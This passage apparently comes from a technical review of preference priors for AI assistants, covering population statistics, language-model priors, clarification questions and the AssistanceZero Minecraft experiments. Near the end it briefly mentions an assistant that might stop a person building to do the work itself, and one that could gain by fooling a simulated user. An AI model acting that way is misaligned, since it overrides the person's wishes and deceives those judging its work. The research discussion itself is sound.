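Designers can also reweight the records to match the known make-up of the people they expect to serve, or give each country or age group its own mean. Both remedies require a sample with enough people from each group and records that show which group each person belongs to.

Priors estimated from a sample of people cannot help those who are missing from it. If the true distribution of tasks is unknown, the question-asking robot of Myers and colleagues starts by giving equal probability to each task it sampled during training. A sample of 100 people has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a preference that one person in a thousand holds. The robot would then give that preference zero probability and could never learn it. Choi and Kim avoid this by reserving a share of the probability for new reward functions, but this requires another hand-written prior.

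### What the records measure

Averaging over many people removes random errors but keeps the errors they share. If many people set the thermostat to 25 because they wrongly believe that the room will warm up faster, the estimated mean preference will be too high, however large the sample. If others set it to 17 because they cannot afford more heating, they will seem to prefer cold rooms. The designer needs a model of human behavior that allows for causes such as false beliefs and limited budgets.

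Choices in the Moral Machine are hypothetical and have no real consequences, which raises a further doubt about the answers. Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that the answers are not arbitrary. Among 1,727 respondents from the United States, people took longer over dilemmas in which the model predicted they would be nearly undecided. This suggests that they were weighing something like the features in the model, but it does not show whether they would choose the same way on a real road, or would want a car to.

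### Situations without statistics

Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Their method worked well in unfamiliar houses, but the kinds of objects and tasks were familiar.

Statistics about people's preferences apply to somewhat more cases when the preferences are described in terms of general features. In the Moral Machine data, a model with weights on abstract features such as age and gender predicted choices better than one with a separate weight for each of the 20 characters. A designer could use the feature weights to predict how people would judge a character who was not in the survey.

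If nobody in the records has ever dealt with a particular feature, such as lava, the hierarchical model has no choices to learn from and relies on its hyperprior, which is the designer's guess. The designer could still use the records to estimate how strongly people usually feel about things and how much they usually disagree, and then assume that the new feature is typical. That assumption would be reasonable for a new colour of paint but dangerous for a new poison. A language model is another possible source of information about unfamiliar cases, because it has learned from descriptions of far more situations than any survey covers.

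### What minorities lose

Poddar and colleagues warn that a single reward model can follow a majority's weak preference even when doing so would seriously harm a minority. In one of their simulations, a standard reward model learned only the larger group's preferences.

A population prior is less harmful than this, because each person's own behaviour can still change the assistant's estimate. But people with unusual preferences have to correct the assistant more often and get worse results until they do, whereas someone who wants 20 degrees in the thermostat example never has to touch the dial.

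Small groups also provide less data about themselves. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), estimating a minority's preferences from its own few comparisons can produce very unreliable rewards. The proposed method learns features from the whole population and uses the minority's data only to determine how much weight each feature gets. This works if the minority cares about the same things as the majority, but to different degrees. The shared features may leave out things the majority never notices, such as whether food is kosher, even if the minority cares about them.

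A designer could instead choose the action that is best for the worst-off group, an objective that *SharedRep-RLHF* adopts from an earlier method. In the thermostat example with two groups, the assistant would then start at about 22.9 degrees, and each group would have an expected squared error of 10.6. Starting at 20.3 degrees gives an expected squared error of 2.3 for the larger group and 33.5 for the smaller one. Treating the groups equally before the first signal therefore raises the average error from 3.9 to 10.6 and makes 95 per cent of people much less comfortable. Asking whether the person feels the cold would help the smaller group more and harm the larger group less.

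Fair treatment also depends on how much each person has at stake. Poddar and colleagues found that their inferred reward functions varied widely in scale between users, and they replaced the rewards with probabilities between 0 and 1. Like the rescaling in the peanut example, this hides differences in how much people have at stake.

### Common preferences as a default

Even perfect statistics about people's preferences would only predict what the next person wants, and wouldn't determine whether an assistant should act on that prediction. The argument for acting on it is that the assistant has to start somewhere. A thermostat must be set to some temperature before anyone has touched it, and choosing the most common preference will disappoint the fewest people. A wrong guess does little harm if the owner can easily change the setting.

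The argument is weaker when the choice affects other people. The characters in the Moral Machine differ in gender, age, fitness and social status. If respondents valued people of high status more, a car with that population prior would start with the same bias, and pedestrians could not correct it. In an assistance game, the pedestrians' interests count only as far as the owner cares about them. Kim and colleagues do not propose a way to combine individual values and group norms into a decision that is best for everyone. A designer can exclude some features, such as social status, from the prior on principle, but the reason for excluding them has to come from outside the statistics.

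A default can also distort later records. Suppose the company ships its thermostats set to 20 degrees, and half of the owners, chosen at random, never adjust them. If the company counts every unchanged setting as a choice, the variance it attributes to preferences falls from 2.25 to about 1.13. The next generation of thermostats would then give an owner's signal a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.36, so people with unusual preferences would have to do more to get the temperature they want. The company could avoid this by varying the initial setting at random and recording how people respond.

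People can object to a default only if they can find out what it is. If a designer publishes the mean and spread of a thermostat's prior, anyone can see that it favours 20 degrees. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* points out that when a neural network learns the prior, the user of the method cannot read off the population mean or tell in which direction the model is pulling a given person's estimate.

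## Language models as a source of priors

A designer can also look for a prior in a language model. These models train on large amounts of text in which people express what they want, including complaints about missed connections and advice on choosing a hotel. To predict the next word in such text, a model has to infer what the writer probably wants, so it may contain a usable prior over human preferences.

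*Everything Is Prediction* gives a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose each training text depends on a hidden "concept" $z$, which could include the writer's wishes. The ideal prediction of the next word $x_{t+1}$ from the earlier words $x_{1:t}$ is then

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid z)\,p(z \mid x_{1:t})\,dz$$

The term $p(z \mid x_{1:t})$ is a posterior over the hidden concept, so an ideal predictor performs Bayesian inference without being programmed to. Real models only approximate this. Reordering the examples in a prompt, for instance, can change their predictions, although it should not.

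There is some evidence that the prior is useful in practice. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), 500 people chose between flights, three at a time. Language models predicted these choices well above chance without any information about the person's earlier choices, probably because most people want similar things, such as a low price. The prior depends on which model the designer uses, however. When asked what an unknown traveller wants, Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured cheaper, shorter and earlier flights. Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, put most of its probability on "no preference" for everything except the number of stops.

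### Three ways to extract the prior

The most direct way to get a prior from a language model is to ask it for probabilities. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then output the probability that each person would answer yes to a new question. They asked for probabilities because, in pilot tests, GPT-4 tended to give the same yes-or-no answer to every question. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three topics: which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept.

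GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than a description written by the participant in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. For email addresses, the written descriptions led to slightly worse predictions than no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

Asking a language model about one feature at a time gives an explicit distribution over $\theta$. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate a user's preference for each flight feature from 1 to 5, and multiplied the resulting probabilities. This treats the preferences as independent, so it misses any tendency for people who pay for direct flights to pay for flexible tickets too. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach outside preference learning in *Using large language models to suggest informative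 prior distributions in Bayesian regression*. Their long prompt also told the models to check their own suggestions.

A designer can instead have the model write many candidate goals or user profiles, and weight each by how well it explains what the user has said. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a stand-in for participants by giving it invented biographies. It imitated people well on the article and email tasks, but not on the moral one.

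*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) starts with a uniform prior over the six possible orderings of a negotiating partner's priorities. A language model scores how compatible the conversation is with each ordering, and a separate program turns the scores into a posterior. Over 1,054 predictions, the mean Brier score, a measure of squared error in the probabilities, was 0.085, while a uniform guess would score at least 0.14. The scores are not true likelihoods, so the posterior's accuracy depends on how well the model judges compatibility.

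Six orderings are easy to list, but most requests allow far more possibilities. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) infers goals from both actions and ambiguous instructions. It checks every combination of goal, plan and command, and acknowledges that this stops working when there are too many combinations. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals expressed in ordinary language, so the designer does not have to list the possible goals in advance.

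The third approach gives the language model a smaller role. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and rank them by importance. A separate Bayesian model used a normal prior for each feature's weight, with a mean of zero and a wider spread for features that GPT-4 ranked higher. The prior therefore reflected GPT-4's judgment of how much each feature was likely to matter, but not of whether the reader would like it.

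The Bayesian model chose each question by its expected information gain. Every question compared two options with two features each, which gives 990 possible comparisons. GPT-4 then put the chosen comparison into plain language. About 40 people tested each version of the system, which then predicted which newspaper article they would choose in each of 15 pairs. With the same questions and answers, the Bayesian model predicted better than GPT-4, and it also chose more useful comparisons. The results were significantly worse when people saw the lists of features without GPT-4's wording.

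Some participants found GPT-4's open-ended questions repetitive. One complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", which Handa and colleagues take as a sign that it relied too heavily on its prior. But open-ended questions worked much better than comparisons when GPT-4 also made the predictions, so the Bayesian system lost useful information by allowing only comparisons. The system also could not add a feature if its original ten left out something important.

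### Booking a flight to Lisbon

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Lisbon and says nothing else. The options are a flight with a stop for €90, a direct flight for €180, and a refundable direct flight for €260. A language model proposes three kinds of traveller and a probability for each. The assistant then estimates, in euros, how much worse off each traveller would be with each flight than with the one that suits them best. All the numbers are invented.

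| Traveller | Probability | One stop | Direct | Direct, refundable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants to save money | 0.6 | 0 | 60 | 140 |
| Wants to save time | 0.3 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| May have to cancel | 0.1 | 60 | 120 | 0 |

If the assistant had to book at once, it would choose the flight with one stop. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = €30, compared with €48 for the direct flight and €108 for the refundable ticket. The assistant can also ask a question first, and each possible question has its own value of information:

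| Question | Expected loss after the answer | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would you pay €90 more to fly direct? | €6 | €24 |
| Is price your main concern? | €12 | €18 |
| Might you have to cancel? | €24 | €6 |
| Window or aisle? | €30 | €0 |

Asking about price reveals slightly more about who the traveller is than asking about flying direct (0.97 bits compared with 0.88), but asking about flying direct is worth more because the answer improves the booking more. Handa and colleagues' system would have asked about price, since it measured how much it learned about the user instead of how much the user would gain.

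Suppose answering a question is as unpleasant for the user as losing €10. The assistant asks whether they would pay €90 more to fly direct, and they say no. This rules out the traveller who wants to save time, so the probability that the user wants to save money rises to 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. Asking about cancellation would now be worth €8.60, which is less than €10, so the assistant books the flight with one stop.

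If the user had mentioned a dog, the language model could have added a fourth kind of traveller, which a program with a fixed list could not have done.

### When models ask, and what they ask about

Language models that act for a user often don't ask for clarification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) gives computer-using agents tasks from simulated users, who leave some requirements unsaid, mostly when they want the agent to find information. On these tasks, only two models asked for clarification in more than 5 per cent of cases, GPT-6 Astra (23.0 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 per cent).

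The questions were often poor as well. The models asked 609 in total, of which 24 per cent concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53 per cent concerned one the user had already stated, and 23 per cent concerned no requirement at all. In the Lisbon example, a question about a stated requirement would be like asking whether the user wants to go to Lisbon. On tasks where the agent had to do something, agents asked in 78 per cent of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16 per cent when the user told them to go ahead, so whether they asked depended partly on instructions about when to ask.

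It is hard to tell from these data how much asking helped, because agents asked more often on difficult tasks and the simulated users sometimes gave answers that conflicted with the task. When runs of the same task were compared, four models scored higher in the runs where they asked a question, and five scored lower.

*iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents that have a record of the user's past behaviour. Some missing details are in the record, while others are available only from the user. Even the best agent asked for only 44.3 per cent of the details that were not in the record. Adding a separate clarification phase raised this share and the success rate, but also led to more unnecessary questions.

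One explanation is that models detect the uncertainty but do not act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports in its subtitle that models "recognize ambiguity but rarely ask". *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) similarly traces the problem to the response-writing stage, where models fail to choose a strategy that suits what they have learned about the user. When the user's preferences were uncertain, responses with a better-matched strategy tended to be more acceptable to users (correlation of 0.61).

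Models can also be bad at choosing questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B learn about users' tastes by asking them to compare two films. The model picked the most informative pair only about once in 500 questions. It opened with the same pair in 38 per cent of conversations, though this can be sensible, because with a fixed prior the same first question may be best for many users. The model did much better at identifying a hidden electronic circuit, where it made the most informative choice 30 per cent of the time.

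The simplest remedy is to limit the number of questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that, in airline and retail tasks, allowing a moderate number of questions raised the average success rate from about 15 per cent to over 21 per cent, but allowing more made the results worse again.

A limit works better if the agent asks useful questions. For *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring in about three-quarters of the cases where they had a preference. The length of the questions mattered much less. The €10 penalty in the Lisbon example is therefore too simple, since users probably mind a question about the price of a direct flight less than one about something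 they have already said.

An agent can also search for the answer instead of asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares asking with further searching, which takes time the agent could spend on other work. The paper also describes a method by Suri and colleagues that separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. Only the user can resolve the first kind, and asking about the second wastes their attention.

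### Whether models update correctly

Qiu and colleagues tested how well language models learn a user's preferences, using a version of a flight-booking task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), in which $\theta$ is a set of weights on features such as price. They created 624 simulated users, one for every combination of five preference levels on four features except the one with no preferences. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user wanted. The researchers compared the models with a program that starts from a uniform prior and applies Bayes' rule exactly. They also had people act as the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

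| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Newer models have replaced these, so the scores do not show how well current systems learn, but the follow-up tests help explain the failure. Gemma did no better after 30 rounds or when prompted to reason step by step, and it did worse for users whose preferences were further from its prior. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes untrained models as falling back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That rule works for most travellers, which is why the same models did well with real people, but a model that follows it does not learn from travellers who want something else.

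Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes. This raised Gemma's accuracy after five rounds from 37 to 76 per cent, while training on the correct answers raised it only to 61 per cent. The program's guesses show a model what to recommend while the user's preferences are still unclear, which it can't learn from an assistant that is always right. Training on random mistakes did not have the same effect.

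Although Gemma had trained only on flights, its accuracy also rose on a shopping task with real products, from 54 to 73 per cent. The trained models also learned from real people, and predicted their choices better than the exact program did. The program checks only whether each reward function is compatible with a choice, so one careless choice can rule out the person's true preferences. The language models were less affected by such inconsistencies.

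In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined whether the trained models had learned to hold beliefs or only to copy recommendations. On new conversations, the Gemma model trained on the program's guesses matched the program's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the one trained on correct answers.

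They also trained simple classifiers to read the program's beliefs about the user from each model's internal activity. The classifiers recovered these beliefs more accurately from the first model than from the second, and could recover almost nothing from the untrained one. When the researchers inserted a different prior into the first model's activity, its recommendations partly changed to match. When they transferred the first model's beliefs to the second, the second improved but still performed worse than the first. This suggests that training on a Bayesian program's guesses improves both the model's beliefs and its use of them, at least in this small task.

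### Overconfidence

To decide whether a question is worth asking, an assistant needs probabilities that match how often it is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studies a task in which a model must work out which of several pieces its partner means. In one measurement, the model was right 53 per cent of the time but its confidence averaged about 97 per cent, so high that an assistant relying on it would hardly ever ask a question.

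The study compares ways of measuring a model's confidence. Asking the model to state a probability for each piece gave better-calibrated results than using the probability of the word it chose. The stated probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, even after the researchers rescaled the word probabilities to correct for overconfidence.

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers can be more useful than the ones it writes out. Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma what a user wanted, then had a separate program use the answer to recommend flights. The recommendations were right 48 per cent of the time when the program used the probabilities Gemma assigned to the possible answers, and 41 per cent when it used the ones Gemma wrote out. Gemma's own recommendations were right 37 per cent of the time.

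A model's recommendations may also not match its stated beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's matched only 53 per cent of the time. A designer who asks a model for its prior may therefore not learn which prior it uses. Handa and colleagues got around this by having a separate program make the decision from the stated beliefs. This raised Gemini's accuracy from 51 to 57 per cent, but it works only when the designer can write down how preferences determine choices.

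### Narrow and stereotyped priors

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions, often with RLHF. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reviews evidence that this training concentrates a model's answers on a single viewpoint, and finds that stronger training makes it harder to steer the model towards other views through the prompt. A designer who samples 20 user profiles from such a model may get 20 nearly identical profiles.

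Suppose the model's probabilities in the Lisbon example were 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, while the true frequencies were still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The assistant would expect to lose only €3.80 by booking the flight with one stop, so it would never ask, and users would lose €30 on average. With the correct probabilities, users would lose €16, including the cost of the question. With equal probabilities for all three travellers, the assistant would ask more than it needed to, but users would still lose only €17 to €19. A prior that is too narrow does far more harm here than one that is too broad, provided that the list of travellers is short and contains the right one.

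*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) attributes the narrowing to training that rewards the single highest-scoring answer and to the fact that most training tasks have only one correct answer. It proposes training on tasks with many valid answers, so that a model asked for a random Asian country learns to name each one equally often. The paper reports that models trained this way give more varied answers, match the intended distributions more closely and are easier to steer through the prompt.

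However, a narrow prior does not explain everything that went wrong in the flight task. Gemma scored about the same before its instruction training as after it. Learning to update also mattered more than starting from the right prior when Qiu and colleagues trained copies of Gemma on Bayesian programs with different priors. A program with Gemma's own narrow prior gave a final accuracy of 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the uniform prior, which matched the simulated users exactly. Even a prior skewed the opposite way from Gemma's led to 66 per cent.

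A model may also infer users' preferences from assumptions about who they are. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked three models to infer a user's race from a prompt, with "unknown" as a possible answer. When the prompt contained no clue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 nearly always answered "White", while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". An assistant that treats one group as the default would start with the wrong prior for everyone else. The same could happen with culture if most of the travel advice in the training text came from a few countries.

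*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that, for some groups, models kept to a stereotyped inference about a user's identity even after the user had stated a different one. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by training a classifier to detect the inferred identity in the model's internal activity, then shifting that activity towards the stated identity. Companies that use a commercial model usually cannot do this because they lack access to its internals. The method also does not help users who never mention their identity. For a task like booking a flight, the assistant can avoid guessing the user's identity by asking about the preference itself, such as how much more the user would pay to fly direct.

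## A test with more than 10^400 possible goals

When there are too many possible goals to list, a designer can also train a neural network to learn the prior from examples. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in their Minecraft Building Assistance Game. In the game, a person builds a house from a plan that only they can see, and an assistant helps them.

### The game and its prior

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell contains one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can do nothing, move one cell, place a block or break one. Every combination of location and block type is a separate action, so there are more than 20,000 actions, although only a few are usually possible at a given moment. The players see each other's moves but cannot send messages, so the assistant has to learn what the person wants by watching them build.

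The reward parameter $\theta$ is the finished house. Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the present state $s$ into that house. If a step leads from $s$ to $s'$, both players receive

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

so a correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, whoever places or breaks it.

The prior is a population prior, estimated from houses that many people built for the CraftAssist dataset when asked to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the houses that were somewhat too large for the grid and split the collection into training and test sets. Each episode begins with a house drawn at random from one of the two sets.

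There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, but the dataset contains far fewer houses. Taken literally, a prior that covers only the training houses gives every test house zero probability. The assistant can help with a new house only if its neural network generalises from the training houses.

### Why standard reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that makes a network's actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. A network trained this way easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. As an assistant that could not see the plan, it contributed nothing, even with a memory of earlier steps.

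Laidlaw and colleagues blame a noisy training signal. The shared reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and a sensible guess about an unseen house sometimes gets a reward of −1. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose reward, so the network learns to do little of either.

An assistant with a very broad prior may do nothing even when a better policy exists. In the earlier example with more than 1,024 equally likely goals, inaction was the best policy available, but in Minecraft there was a better one that PPO failed to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the blocks an untrained assistant places are correct. Its average reward per block is then −0.9, so it can improve quickly by placing fewer blocks. Blocks that continue a row the person has started might be right 90 per cent of the time and earn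 0.8 on average, but the assistant has to learn this before it stops placing blocks altogether. When inaction is the best policy, a designer could get the assistant to act by changing the prior or, if it can ask questions, reducing the penalty for asking them. PPO's failure called for a better learning algorithm with the same prior.

Some changes to the training helped slightly. One rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building so it could do the work itself. Another gave the network extra credit for choosing the right type of block. The best version built 7 per cent of the house. Also training PPO to predict the goal did not improve on this, which suggests that a goal predictor helps little unless the assistant plans with its predictions.

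### Predicting the house and planning with the prediction

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero simulates possible moves before choosing one, and for this it needs to know the reward and the next state. An assistant knows neither, because both depend on the hidden house. AssistanceZero's network therefore learns to predict them. From the history $h$ of the game so far, it produces four outputs:

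- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- for every cell, a probability for each type of block that the finished house might have there;
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

The search starts from the present position. It picks a promising action for the assistant, draws an action for the person from the network's predictions, and works out the resulting state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses:

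$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

where $h'$ is the history after both actions. The search continues in this way until it reaches a position it has not tried before, asks the network how good that position is, and passes the answer back to the earlier moves. During training it repeats this 100 times before each action, and the assistant tends to choose the action that the search tried most often.

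The formula uses an average reward, but the search recalculates the average after each simulated action by the person. It can therefore account for what the assistant would learn by waiting to see what the person does. An assistant that averaged once and then optimised the result, as in the paperclip example, would miss this.

Predicting each cell separately keeps the problem manageable. The network gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 in total, instead of one for each of $10^{400}$ houses. These probabilities do not include information about which blocks go together, such as whether a wall is all stone or all wood. But each action changes only one cell, so the probabilities for that cell are enough to calculate the action's expected reward. The network can still account for links between cells when it updates. For example, after the person places one stone block, it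 can raise the probability of stone throughout the wall.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five errors:

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda_2 (\hat V - G)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta \mid h) \\ & + \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h) \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a^H \mid h) \end{aligned}$$

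The first term moves the network's choices $\pi$ closer to the search's, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The second compares the predicted future reward $\hat V$ with the reward $G$ that followed. The third and fifth penalise the network for giving low probability to the true house and to the person's actual next action.

The goal predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, which would leave the assistant predicting that everyone wanted one of those. The fourth term counters this by penalising the network for moving far from $\hat p_{\text{old}}$, the prediction it made when it first collected the data. Without this term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25 to 18 per cent in a smaller test, although the margins of error overlapped. Removing the network's memory reduced the assistant's contribution to nothing, presumably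 because the assistant could not combine evidence from the person's successive actions.

### Choosing a model of the builder

The assistant needs a lot of practice, so it trains with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two assumed that people act to maximise reward, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses. There were 18 recorded episodes, and an experienced player helped in half of them. The last three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with planning. It runs a tree search for actions that earn reward, but starts from the imitation model's prediction of what a person would do.

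The table compares the best imitation and piKL models with the other two. Lower prediction error means the model gave higher probability to what real people did when building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-maximising, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
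| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

If the errors are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the approximately Boltzmann model's error of 12.23 is worse than the score of about 9.9 from guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions. The model built efficiently and gave very little probability to the slower, less direct actions people take. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built too slowly.

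Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL because it predicted almost as well and built at about a human pace. They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst. So even an assistant with a good prior over houses can learn the wrong behaviour from an unrealistic human model.

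### Results with simulated and real builders

The first comparison used an imitation model as the builder and 1,000 episodes with houses from the test set:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Assistant's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Also rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
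| Also given credit for block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person placed or broke about a fifth fewer blocks, and the pair completed more of the house. The assistant did equally well when it used only the network's first choice during the test, without searching. Tree search therefore helped mainly in training, by giving the network good examples to copy.

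Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their method with the usual way of training language models. They trained one network to predict a simulated builder's actions without seeing the plan, much as a language model learns to predict text. They then fine-tuned a copy to imitate the expert human helper. With the piKL model as the builder, these two assistants built 2 to 3 per cent of the house, compared with 26 per cent for an AssistanceZero assistant. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to learn from. It also leaves out RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues found hard to apply because people cannot easily judge whether one step left was more helpful than one step up.

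Sixteen people took part in the final study. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. The participants did not know which assistant they were working with, and none of the assistants had seen the houses before. On average, participants rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

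In videos of the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant began digging inside a foundation after a person outlined it. It kept building a roof while the person worked elsewhere. In another case, it built the walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the mistake and helped remove the rest.

### Why so many goals did not stop the assistant

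Many possible houses share the same foundation and differ in their windows and roofs, so digging the foundation is useful for nearly all of them, just as clearing the worktop was in the kitchen example.

Houses also have enough structure that one part can provide evidence about another. Suppose a wall has 20 cells that can each be filled or empty, which gives about a million patterns. Two assistants both give every pattern some probability, and both start with a 50 per cent probability that any given cell should be filled. The first treats the cells as independent. The second gives equal probability to a mostly solid wall, where each cell has a 90 per cent chance of being filled, and a mostly open one, where each has a 10 per cent chance.

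If the person works from left to right and fills the first three cells, the first assistant learns nothing about the other 17. A block in any of them still has an expected reward of zero. For the second assistant, the three blocks are 729 times as likely if the wall is mostly solid than if it is mostly empty. The assistant therefore gives each remaining cell a 90 per cent chance of being filled, and can expect to earn about 0.8 for each block it adds, or 13.6 in total. The two priors have the same support and the same initial uncertainty about each cell, but only the second lets the assistant learn about the remaining cells from the ones the person has filled.

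In the Minecraft game, this structure came from the dataset. The training and test houses were different, but people had built both in response to the same request. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can learn and use a complex prior when it has suitable examples. It did not test how to obtain such a prior for an open-ended task, or how the assistant would respond to someone who wanted to build something other than a house, such as a bridge.

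The task was favourable in other ways too. Each participant had an exact plan on the screen, so there was a true $\theta$ that did not change, and nobody had to work out what they liked. Mistakes were also easy to undo. A misplaced block takes one action to remove, whereas an assistant that books the wrong flight or deletes a file may not be able to reverse the mistake.

### The plan for language models

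Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train language models in the same way. The person and the assistant would take turns sending messages. A large collection of written task descriptions would replace the houses. A second language model, prompted with one of these descriptions, would play the person. When the conversation ended, a third model that could see the description would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

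Such an assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because it would earn its reward at the end of the conversation. It would also have less reason to deceive, since fooling the simulated person would not fool the judge. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass. If the person could not see some of the tests, the assistant would still gain by fixing bugs the person had not noticed.

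The company Gensyn has since tried parts of this plan. It released an open-source Minecraft assistant based on the AssistanceZero set-up, described in *Introducing BlockAssist*, but no longer maintains it, according to *BlockAssist (Paused)*. Its *Introducing CodeAssist* presents a research prototype that applies the idea to coding.

The choice of simulated user mattered a great deal. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small language models using a hidden goal, a simulated user and judges that could see the goal. They varied only the simulated user, and they took the goals from real conversations with chatbots. In a later comparison, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements and compared the trained assistants with the original one.

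An assistant trained with a language model prompted to play a user won 51 per cent of these comparisons, no better than chance, even though its score with its own simulated user had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. An assistant whose simulated user had been fine-tuned on real people's messages won 58 per cent. Using a larger model as the simulated user produced a significantly better assistant only when that model was fine-tuned. Prompted models tend to be clear and cooperative in ways that real users often are not. Laidlaw and colleagues had mentioned fine-tuning on human conversations as a possible extra, but this evidence suggests it may be essential.

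The separate judge may be less important for performance. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained on rewards from the simulated user did better than those trained on an external judge's scores, and took less computation to train. However, an assistant rewarded by the simulated user can gain by fooling that user, which is the incentive Laidlaw and colleagues wanted the judge to remove.

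None of these experiments tests where the prior over tasks should come from. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids the question by training assistants to help people solve more tasks more quickly, without inferring what those people intend. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues keep the assistance game but do not train the assistant in it. They argue that AssistanceZero and similar methods cannot handle goals written in ordinary language, and that a designer may have no trustworthy prior over such goals.

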